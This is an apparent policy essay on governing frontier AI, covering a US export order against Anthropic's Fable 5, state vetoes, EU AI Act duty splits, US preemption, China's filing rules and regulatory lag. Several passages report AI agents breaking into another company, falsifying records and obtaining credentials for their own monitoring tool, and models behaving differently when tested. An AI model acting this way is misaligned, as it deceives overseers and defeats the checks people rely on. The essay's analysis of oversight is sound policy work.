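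The government eased the controls in stages. On June 26 it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026), and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune.

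There are good reasons to suspect a political motive. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. But Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked at least one rival, OpenAI, to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the new model's users.

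The public evidence does not settle the motive, which is very hard to establish because the government published neither a standard that Fable had failed nor evidence of the danger. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that the department could have ended the speculation by explaining the threat and what a company must do about it. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators were still asking the administration how it judges a model's risk to national security, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

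### The argument for a state veto

A state veto is a legal power to refuse a model's release or use. The case for one depends on five claims.

1. A model could cause harm that no later fine or lawsuit could repair.
2. Its developer might go ahead anyway.
3. Tests can identify such a model in time.
4. Officials would use a veto competently and fairly.
5. Blocking the model would make people safer even if someone else builds a similar one.

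The claim about irreparable harm is hard to dispute, since a company can't compensate the victims of a pandemic. Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause is decent evidence that developers might go ahead. Companies sometimes hold models back, but the public can't know whether they will next time.

Testing is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those but also fails 10% of the safe ones. The government would block 16 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so about six in seven of its vetoes would be mistakes. Four dangerous models would still get through. Real tests could be better or worse, and evaluation awareness would make them worse.

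Mistaken vetoes are tolerable if they are short. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks and came back with a better filter, and a delay like that is acceptable if the alternative is a small chance of a catastrophe. Approving a dangerous model is a more serious mistake, because official approval may make people less careful with it. The burden of proof also matters. If developers must prove that a model is safe, few could do so with today's tests, but if the government must prove danger, it will block only the clearest cases. Amodei's proposal seems closer to the second rule, which is a sensible start for public releases. Developers should have to prove that a model is safe before they publish its weights, however, because nobody can reverse that.

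The Commerce Department's order is the best available evidence on whether officials would be fair, and it is discouraging. It also shows that a government can block a model without an AI-specific veto, by stretching a law written for other purposes. Legislators who refuse to create a veto therefore leave companies exposed to political misuse of laws that set no standards for when a model can be blocked. Rozenshtein similarly concludes that Congress should create a proper framework if the federal government is going to switch models on and off.

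A statute could still make abuse easier, because a hostile administration would no longer need a strained legal theory to block a model. Congress should therefore require an outside assessment before any veto, except a brief emergency one, and written reasons afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues add two useful limits on the supervisor they propose: a fast right of appeal and an emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. Under those rules, Anthropic could have shown an independent body within days that weaker models did the same thing.

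The order also illustrates the objection about foreign rivals. One of the models that matched Fable's demonstration was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so the ban denied attackers very little. A veto is most useful when a model can do something dangerous that no other available model can. Even then it only delays the danger, but defenders can use the delay, as the decision to restore Mythos 5 first to people who protect networks suggests. A few months may be enough to fix many software flaws, but would help much less against a biological weapon, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

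A veto could also entrench the largest companies, which can most easily afford the tests and the lawyers. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, which plans to spend heavily on promoting its proposal. His threshold based on computing power would exempt most small firms, but a new rival that crossed it would face the same costs as Anthropic with far less revenue. The government could pay for the tests itself or fund them through a levy that rises with a company's sales. It should not exempt small companies from the veto, because their models can be just as dangerous.

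## Duties that overlap, conflict or belong to no one

An overlap occurs when more than one party holds the same duty or power. If every current proposal for stop authority became law, for example, a federal agency, the state of California and the European Commission could each order Anthropic to shut down the same model. An overlap becomes a conflict when the company can't obey both orders, as would happen if California ordered a shutdown while a federal agency ordered Anthropic to keep the model running for the military. A gap is a duty that nobody holds. For example, none of the reporting laws compared earlier requires a developer to tell a victim that the developer's agent has broken in.

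Legislators can settle some conflicts in advance by stating which rule takes precedence. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months, unless data-protection law requires them to delete personal data sooner.

Overlaps are harder to judge because adding a second check can let either fewer or more errors through. Suppose an AI system's filter and a hospital pharmacist each catch 90 of every 100 dangerous errors. If their failures are unrelated, only one error in 100 gets past both. The political scientist Martin Landau used this kind of reasoning in 1969 to defend duplication in government, which reformers usually treated as waste. But if the filter's developer and the pharmacist each take less care because the other is there, and each check catches only 60 errors, 16 get past both, compared with 10 for one careful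 checker.

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, warned of this effect in a 2004 article about guards at nuclear plants. He also warned that one failure can disable several safeguards at once. For example, a developer and a deployer that read the same log will both be fooled if an agent falsifies it. Hugging Face was a useful backup for OpenAI in July because it had its own security staff and its own reasons to look for intruders.

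### How the AI Act splits duties between companies

The Act's rules for high-risk systems put most of the work on the provider, the company that builds the system. The provider must manage the risks, write instructions and make human oversight possible. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow those instructions, choose competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If the system appears dangerous, the deployer must suspend its use and tell the provider.

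Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. Uuk reports that this requirement applies from December 2, 2027, and that the Commission is consulting on a template. The duty covers public bodies and some private ones, but only for certain uses. A public hospital would need an assessment for software that ranks emergency patients, but apparently not for a prescribing tool that is high-risk because it is a medical device.

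A deployer can become a provider, with all of a provider's duties, in three ways under Article 25:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, in a way the original provider did not plan for
- it changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk

The original provider must then give the new provider the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. A vendor can therefore add one sentence to its terms and leave a careless customer with a provider's duties but little of the information needed to carry them out.

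Under a separate Commission guideline for general-purpose models, an organization that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A hospital that fine-tunes the model on its own records with 10²¹ operations uses a ten-thousandth of the threshold, so it doesn't become the provider. A company that crosses the threshold takes on duties only for its modification.

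Contracts divide much of the remaining responsibility. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. Companies can also agree on who pays if something goes wrong, but they generally can't sign away a duty to the regulator. Rebranding is an exception, because the Act lets a contract leave the provider's duties with the original company. Companies also can't use a contract to avoid injured people's claims under the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. A small hospital probably has to accept the vendor's terms, unlike the banks that negotiate special terms with developers.

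### A hospital, an agent and a wrong prescription

In this invented case, a European hospital uses an agent to renew prescriptions. A software firm built the agent on another company's general-purpose model. A surgeon tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner before an operation and records this in a letter, but nobody updates the medication list. The agent reads only the list and renews the prescription. Nobody notices the mistake because the hospital lets the agent send "routine renewals" to the pharmacy without approval. The patient takes the drug and bleeds badly during surgery.

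| Party | What it could have done | What it will probably say |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model to ask whether other records exist | It never saw the hospital's records or chose its settings |
| Agent firm | Made the agent read letters, or hold every order for a high-risk drug | Its instructions told hospitals to have a pharmacist check |
| Hospital | Required approval for blood thinners | The firm sold the agent as suitable for routine renewals |

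The hospital and the agent firm are the most at fault. The hospital decided not to have anyone look at the orders. The firm knew which records its agent could not access, and it offered a setting that contradicted its own instructions. Their duties overlapped, and each relied on the other. The model developer has a better excuse, unless it knew that its model tended to treat incomplete records as complete.

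The patient doesn't have to settle these questions before making a claim. Under the new directive, the maker of a defective product or component is liable even if it was not careless. If both makers are liable, the patient can claim the whole sum from either. Any claim against the hospital would be separate, under national negligence law.

The result could change if the firm had sold the agent only for booking appointments and the hospital had connected it to the pharmacy itself. The hospital would then have changed the agent's purpose and might count as its provider. Most of the Act's duties for AI in medical devices don't apply until August 2028.

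Model updates probably also leave a gap in responsibility. The agent might read the letters correctly for a year, then start misreading them after the developer updates the model. The Act requires the developer to keep its documentation up to date, but it sets no notice period for a change in behaviour. The contracts should therefore say who retests the agent before an update reaches patients. The agent firm is the obvious choice because it already has the tests, and the hospital can require approval for every order until the firm has finished retesting.

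### Control over a model and authority over an action

No filter on the model would have reliably prevented this accident, because renewing a blood thinner is usually right, and whether it was right this time depended on one patient's letter. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) argues that the developer knows most about what a model can do and should be able to limit the model, but doesn't know facts of this kind, such as an organisation's contracts, its approval chain or the damage a particular action could cause. Wang concludes that the organisation that authorises an action and answers for it should have the final say over it.

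In Wang's deliberately ordinary examples, an agent sends documents to an outside law firm, changes a setting in a payment system or gives a contractor temporary access to a network. Each looks like a normal command to the developer, but the customer knows whether the law firm is approved, whether the payment system is in use and who may grant the access.

Wang also cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology executives said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. The survey supports a narrower point than Wang's, because giving these executives formal authority won't help if the software doesn't let them use it. Wang recognises part of this problem when asking whether a system waits for approval or only requests it while the action goes ahead. In the hospital case, only the agent firm could make the system wait.

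One objection is that thousands of deployers will make inconsistent and sometimes bad decisions. Wang replies that developers can set a minimum standard for everyone, and deployers can add their own decisions to it. Another objection is that a deployer can't see catastrophic risks in time. Wang concedes this and accepts that a developer may deserve an emergency veto over a dangerous model. Wang's position is therefore compatible with the public stop powers discussed earlier, since a hospital's approval of a prescription has no bearing on whether the same model can help make a pathogen.

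The argument is convincing on who should approve ordinary actions, but it has two weaknesses. Wang works for a private company and recommends a record-keeping design from Wang's own earlier paper. Wang also describes the deployer as the party that bears the consequences, but in a hospital the patient bears the worst of them, so deployers too need to be accountable to someone.

### Who may regulate AI in the United States

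Governments can also hold overlapping duties. One way to remove the overlap is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Preemption can also create a gap if the federal government removes a state duty and puts nothing in its place.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considered onerous. In it, he directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify them and withhold some broadband money from states that have them. He also called for a draft federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

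An executive order can't displace a state law by itself. Only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress gave it, can do that. New York and Illinois went ahead with their safety laws despite the order.

The task force can ask judges to strike down state laws, but one of its main arguments, that these laws burden commerce between states more than the Constitution allows, is hard to make. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. A safety law that treats Californian and Texan developers alike looks at least as defensible.

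In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, claiming that the law takes trade secrets and compels speech. If courts accepted the speech argument, their ruling could also threaten a federal disclosure law, so the industry would not necessarily get the single national standard it says it wants.

Congress has tried several times to preempt state AI laws. The House approved a ten-year moratorium on them in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove its own version from the bill. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed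 Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft would displace state laws on AI development, which probably includes much of what California, New York and Illinois require. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that by mid-September the window for action before the elections was "essentially shut".

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will control them from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees a chance for light regulation that addresses the main concerns. President Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, so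 neither side can easily get what it wants alone. A bill that only wipes out state laws will struggle in Congress, and Trump would probably veto one that only adds duties. The most likely compromise would give companies a single national rule in exchange for stricter federal duties. The state laws remain in place until a compromise passes.

### How much the state laws differ

Opponents of a patchwork of state laws point out that a frontier model is the same product everywhere. If states disagree about how to make it safe, they argue, the developer has to follow the strictest state's rules, and Californian legislators end up making rules for Texans who never elected them. Each additional law also requires more lawyers and filings, which small companies can least afford.

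Supporters of state action often quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state may "serve as a laboratory" for new policies. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches. Every state had such a law by 2018, but there is still no general federal equivalent. Supporters can argue that consumers got protection years earlier than they otherwise would have, while opponents can point to the 50 versions of the rule that companies have to follow.

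State safety laws for the largest AI developers overlap but barely conflict. Only three states have passed comparable laws of this kind, and all three use the same thresholds and cover the same ten topics. A developer that writes a detailed framework, reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor to comply with Illinois's law would satisfy most of what all three require. Critics of the patchwork of state laws often cite the more than 1,000 AI bills that legislators introduced in 2025. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures that passed that year, in 38 states, and many of them dealt with matters such as deepfakes or the government's own use of AI.

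The rules differ more for businesses that use AI in ordinary decisions. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of some hiring software, while an Illinois law in force since January 2026 bans discriminatory uses and requires employers to notify workers, but doesn't require an audit. A small vendor that sells in both places can reasonably complain about having to deal with different rules. The case for preemption is therefore stronger for laws on everyday uses than for laws on AI development, which the June draft would displace.

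States cannot fully serve as laboratories for AI safety rules. If the Illinois audit makes a model safer, it does so in every state, so nobody can measure the effect by comparing Illinois with a state that has no audit. States can still learn whether their requirements are workable, including whether anyone reads the filings and whether auditors can get the documents they need. A federal law that kept the state duties as a minimum until its own rules took effect would preserve what the states learn and avoid a gap in regulation.

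### How China assigns and enforces duties

China's central government writes the rules and checks many AI services before the public can use them. The Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, put the main duties on whoever offers a service to the public, even if another company built the model. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had recorded 302 filed services. An app that uses an already filed model can register locally through a simpler process.

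A technical standard behind the filing process sets numerical targets for refusals, which American and European legislators have avoided doing. A service should refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. The second target is a sensible way to stop companies from refusing everything. But the forbidden material includes content that undermines state power, so the test measures political obedience along with safety, and a high score is weak evidence of whether a model would help with a pathogen.

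The state also enforces these rules. In June 2025 the regulator reported that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. These are the government's own figures, and they don't show whether the actions were fair or made anyone safer. But they do suggest that Chinese companies have more reason to expect enforcement than New York employers do under the city's hiring law.

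The Interim Measures don't cover companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They therefore wouldn't cover an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and they probably wouldn't cover a hospital agent that only staff use. China has since issued rules on labelling AI-generated content and on human-like companions, as well as official guidance on agents, and these may narrow the gap.

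These rules appear in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment of 24 countries by the World Internet Conference and Chinese research institutes, with contributors from several countries. It uses public information up to August 31, 2026, and groups 22 indicators under six headings.

| Arrangement | Share of countries where it is relatively stable |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
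| Independent verification | More than 40% |
| Responsibility for AI agents | About a third |
| Boundaries of responsibility between parties | About a quarter |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |

The World Internet Conference warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking. The results describe arrangements that governments have published, so a country could do well even if its regulator never acts. Still, they fit the rest of the evidence that governments find it easier to set up institutions and write standards than to decide who is accountable when something fails.

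### What Britain and Canada want to coordinate

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

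These are principles that have not yet gone through the four steps needed to turn them into enforced rules. Britain has started on the measurable test, since its AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The institute also offers to evaluate companies' models and share its expertise with other countries. The announcement names no penalty and no one who could order a company to stop, so each state would presumably have to provide both itself.

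Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek international agreement before it introduces an AI law of its own. This avoids writing rules that a later agreement would replace, but it means Britain will be asking others to accept independent checks that it doesn't require itself. A planned cybersecurity law shows the sort of gap this can leave. It would cover data centres and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent broke into a British power company, the company would have to report the attack, but the bill as the government describes it puts no such duty on the agent's developer.

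G20 agreements usually need every member's consent, and the members disagree about how to govern AI. In September they all endorsed the "Carolina principles", which favour existing sector rules and new regulation only for novel problems, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). At the same meeting China called for the United Nations to be the main channel for setting standards, Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) reports. Later that month 20 countries asked for stronger oversight at the UN while the United States rejected regulation, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). A compact all these governments can sign may be little stricter than what companies have already promised.

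Canada proposes a permanent body, the Technology Stability Board. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has discussed an AI safety organisation with other G7 governments and wants the board set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November asked them to support the board.

The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the banking crisis. Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired that board from 2011 to 2018. The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports that he sees a similar danger in depending on a few AI models. When the US government's June order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, customers in Canada lost it too, and the Canadian government had no say.

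The Financial Stability Board watches for risks that cross borders, recommends standards and has members review one another's progress. Its decisions don't bind anyone, and national regulators still inspect and punish banks. If Canada copies this design, an AI board could agree on a common incident form, track which models many countries depend on and warn members when one of those models fails. Governments would keep the power to issue fines and to license or stop a model, and could still cut off foreign users as the United States did.

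The Financial Stability Board's members are mostly central banks, finance ministries and regulators with strong powers at home, so they can quickly turn a recommendation into a rule. Few countries have an AI regulator that could do the same. A new AI board would also join a UN scientific panel and an international network of government testing bodies. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create another body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. With so many bodies, each government could leave a difficult problem to the forum it prefers.

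A good first step would be to make a board responsible for a small task, such as keeping a list of one emergency contact in each country. A company in OpenAI's position after the Medicare breach would then know whom to call. Each member could require its developers to call the listed contacts within a fixed number of hours. The United States and China could both join without agreeing on when to stop a model.

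## Whether institutions can keep pace with capability

Governments may need years to set up an international board, and AI companies will release many new models in the meantime. This is an example of the pacing problem, the tendency of a technology to change faster than the rules and institutions that govern it. In 2011, the legal scholar Gary Marchant wrote that the problem leaves some technologies under rules that no longer fit them and others without meaningful oversight. Both have happened with frontier AI. California had to use a general nuisance law against OpenAI, and no law clearly required the company to report the Hugging Face break-in.

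Legislators who try to act earlier face the Collingridge dilemma, which the British historian of science David Collingridge set out in 1980. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). Once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. In one of his examples, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

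AI fits this description only partly. Companies replace their models every few months and can change a filter in days, so a model already in use is easier to alter than millions of cars on the road. Published weights are an exception, because nobody can take them back. Investment is also hard to redirect. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. The "evidence dilemma" behind California's SB 53 closely resembles Collingridge's, and the state responded by collecting evidence first.

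### Four lags and how long they last

An institution can be slow to notice a risk, agree on a rule, build the capacity to apply it, or check each new model. Shortening one lag may not shorten the others. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI in robots, divides the lags similarly and proposes measuring them, for example by how long reports take to arrive and institutions take to respond. Recent dates allow some rough measurements for frontier AI.

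| Lag | Start and end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a risk | OpenAI staff see unauthorised agent traffic in May 2026 and understand it in July | About two months |
| Agreeing on a rule and bringing it into force | The Commission proposes the AI Act in April 2021 and can enforce its rules on general-purpose models from August 2026 | Over five years |
| Revising a rule | Governor Newsom signs SB 53 in September 2025, and his office releases proposals to go beyond it in November 2026 | Almost 14 months, with no new law yet |
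| Building capacity | California enacts AB 1405 in September 2026, and its registry of AI auditors is due by January 2029 | Almost 28 months |
| Checking | Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | Four months |

Legislators spent only part of the five years before enforcement arguing about the AI Act, and about two of those years were a waiting period they chose. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the Act entered into force in August 2024, that the duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and that enforcement began a year after that. The Hugging Face break-in happened about three weeks before enforcement began. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes a European association of small technology companies that called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence".

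California's proposals came less than 11 months after SB 53 took effect. Newsroom America reports that they resulted from an executive order Newsom issued in September. So officials and experts wrote them in less than three months, but turning them into law will take longer.

The capacity lag gets less attention than the others, but it may be the hardest to shorten in an emergency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft would have had auditors enrol from January 2027, two years sooner than the final law does. California also has until 2028 to set up a process for choosing independent verification organisations, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In Europe, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) found that most member states were not on track to set up their supervisory authorities by August 2026, and the AI Office's request for 38 more staff depends on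 the EU's 2027 budget. Governments can hire and train testers before a rule is final, because almost any rule will need them.

By Amodei's account, AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the biggest AI companies in four years. That is less time than the AI Act took to get from proposal to enforcement. Progress also seems to be speeding up, since METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Releases are also frequent. On November 18, 2026, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models.

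### How many models appear before the report

Suppose a company keeps releasing four models every seven weeks, or about one every 12 days, and an outside assessor needs four months to study one of them. The company will release about ten newer models before the assessor reports on the first.

Hiring more assessors only partly helps. With ten teams working in parallel, every model would get a report, but each report would still be ten models behind the latest release. The result depends much more on the assessors' job than on their number.

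| The assessor's job | What happens at this rate of release | What the assessor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test one finished model | About ten newer models appear before the report | Anything that changed in the newer models |
| Examine the company's process | The report applies to later models too, as long as the company keeps the process | A dangerous model that gets through a sound process |
| Monitor continuously | Some warnings arrive within days, whichever model is in use | Problems that take months of study to understand |
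| Approve each release | No model appears before its report, but one team can approve only three a year | Models that the company uses only in-house |

Requiring a four-month study before each release would cut this company's output from about 30 models a year to three. Some people would welcome that, but the company could respond by keeping more models in-house, where they might be harder to see. A better design would require a full study of each new generation and a short review of later versions. If the short review took a week, the company could still release a model every 12 days. The assessor would have to decide which versions count as minor, because the company would be tempted to describe all of them that way.

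Some checks are also much faster than others. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites an investigation by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. Investigators posing as attackers obtained usable plans for a bombing and a power-grid attack in less than 12 hours with each of four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. One successful attack is enough to expose a weak guardrail, although even months of failed attempts can't prove that a guardrail will hold. Governments could therefore run quick attacks on every model and reserve long studies for a few.

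Newsom's plan, as Kornbluh describes it, would have state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest developers. Continuous oversight suits the pace of releases better than a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, but an auditor who spends years inside one company may come to share its assumptions. The state could limit this risk by rotating the auditors.

### The claim that law cannot keep up

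People draw opposite conclusions from the pacing problem. Amodei calls the policy apparatus "slow and rickety" and wants stricter laws as soon as possible. Others conclude that governments should leave guardrails to companies, an argument that depends on four premises.

1. AI changes faster than legislatures can act.
2. A rule based on today's models will therefore be out of date before anyone can enforce it.
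3. Regulators can't update the rule in time.
4. An outdated rule is worse than none.

AI capability usually advances faster than legislation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one about electricity costs.

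Legislatures can act quickly, however. DW reported that in early 2026 people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make and share millions of sexually explicit images of women and children. By May 7, EU negotiators had agreed to ban AI apps that "undress" people, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The ban took effect on December 2, less than a year after the incidents. Negotiators could move quickly partly because the harm was visible and they could add the ban to the Digital Omnibus, a bill already going through Parliament. Warnings that companies might lose control of future models involve neither a visible harm nor a bill already in progress.

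Officials can act faster still by using an existing law. The Commerce Department blocked Fable 5 three days after its release, but it had to stretch rules meant for exports. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare this kind of shortcut to the hasty patches programmers accept to meet a deadline, each of which makes the next change harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to rebuild the regulatory foundations and create an expert agency.

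Specific rules go out of date more easily than general ones. Both the AI Act and SB 53 identify the most capable models by the computing power used to train them. Developers can now also improve a model's answers by using more computing power each time it answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this may weaken such thresholds. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations falls just below the EU's threshold, however long it reasons about each question. But the duty in Article 55 of the AI Act to assess and mitigate systemic risks doesn't mention any technique, so it should still make sense in ten years. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly predicts that effective regulation will rely less on one exhaustive statute than on connected instruments, such as evaluation standards and reviews linked to capability thresholds.

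The third premise is partly within legislators' control. The AI Act lets the Commission change the computing threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. California's legislature chose not to delegate this power.

The last premise is the least convincing. An outdated rule can do harm, for example by requiring useless tests or by reassuring people about a model that nobody has examined properly, but companies' own rules go out of date too. OpenAI decided which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate only after its agents had attacked another company, and without a law, nobody outside OpenAI could have made it decide sooner.

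### Rules that can change

The simplest way to keep a law current is to schedule reviews. SB 53 already provides for yearly ones, but nobody has to act on the recommendations. A year is also a long time at the current pace. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Attaching reviews to a bill that legislators have to consider could make them matter. Congress passes a defence bill every year, and a regular AI bill would give it a similar occasion to fix mistakes.

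Delegated updates are faster because an agency makes them. Kornbluh describes a framework from Senator Mark Kelly that would give technical, health and national security agencies six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards for each, and to publish them. The agencies could miss the deadline, lack the expertise or give in to the companies. A U.S. president may also interfere. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court now lets presidents fire the leaders of most independent agencies without giving a reason, and that judges no longer have to accept an agency's interpretation of a statute.

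Kornbluh proposes writing specific duties into the statute, along with default rules that apply automatically if an agency misses its deadline. The EU instead postponed its duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. Companies could gain from delay under the EU's approach, but a strict default would make them want the agency to finish the standard. Companies would need to be able to operate under the default for a while, though, or an understaffed agency could shut down harmless products by missing its deadline.

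A law or contract can also set triggers in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate the response during a crisis. Stock exchanges do this when they halt trading after prices fall by a fixed amount. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. The developer would also state beforehand which checks it must complete before the next step. They call unanswered questions carried into the next generation "review debt". They warn that companies could manipulate these measures, for example by starting the building clock late or defining the review too narrowly to include the difficult questions. An outside supervisor would therefore have to keep the records.

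Even a well-designed trigger can't bind a company that is free to remove it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause months before it met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. A trigger in a statute would be harder to drop, but the measurement could still be ambiguous. If a law had required special permission once AI doubled the speed of a company's progress, METR's best guess for Anthropic would have been right at the line, with a wide margin of error. The law would need to specify who decides unclear cases and whether development can continue in the meantime.

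Amodei's essay would benefit from a trigger of this kind. He writes that the most powerful systems may, "perhaps relatively soon", need rules more like those for nuclear materials than those for aircraft, but he doesn't propose a measurement governments could use to determine when that time has come. If they wait until everyone agrees that it has, they will face Collingridge's dilemma again.

### Using AI to check AI

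Regulators could use AI to speed up their work. An AI system could compare a new safety framework with the previous version, sort incident reports by urgency, or search a company's test records.

Suppose a regulator receives 100,000 transcripts of agents at work, and 50 of them contain a serious breach. An AI reviewer catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts. People have to read about 1,045 transcripts, 45 of which contain real breaches. At ten minutes each, reading them takes one person about a month, compared with about nine years for all 100,000. The AI reviewer misses five breaches, but a small office could not have read all the transcripts itself.

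This needs secure computers, access to the transcripts, and people who can recognise a bad answer. Its failures could also be hard to notice. If the regulator checks a developer using the developer's own model, the reviewer may share the blind spots of the model it checks, or even favour it. The five missed breaches might be the worst ones, because an agent that hides its actions well enough to fool a person may fool the reviewer too. OpenAI's agents falsified records and obtained credentials for the tool monitoring them, so a regulator can't assume that the transcripts are accurate or that its own tools are safe.

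A regulator should use models from more than one developer, take some records directly from the computers instead of from the agents, and have people read a random sample of the transcripts that the AI did not flag. The regulator could also insert known breaches to measure how many the reviewer catches. AI is better suited to finding cases for officials to examine than to deciding whether a company has broken the law, because the company has a right to reasons that a court can review.

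AI can shorten the noticing and checking lags in this way. It does much less for the other lags, because legislators still have to agree and the regulator still needs legal powers. The companies will also have the newest models first, so officials limited to public models may always be checking stronger systems with weaker ones. Governments could ask for early access to frontier models so that officials can use them for oversight as well as test them.

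### Slowing development

The remaining option is to slow the technology instead of speeding up the institutions. In the earlier example, the company could release one model every four months, so that each four-month assessment could finish before the next release. A rule could also slow training or internal research, which matters more if the main danger comes from models the company never releases. Kornbluh reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning recursive self-improvement.

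A company cannot slow its rivals by slowing itself, so a slowdown needs a rule that covers all the leading developers and a way to verify compliance, probably by monitoring large amounts of computing power. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that development could move to countries with weaker oversight. It also suggests that a large, visible accident could turn public opinion against further scaling and make it politically impossible. An accident would be a terrible way to get a slowdown, and a law written afterward might be as badly designed as the Commerce Department's order.

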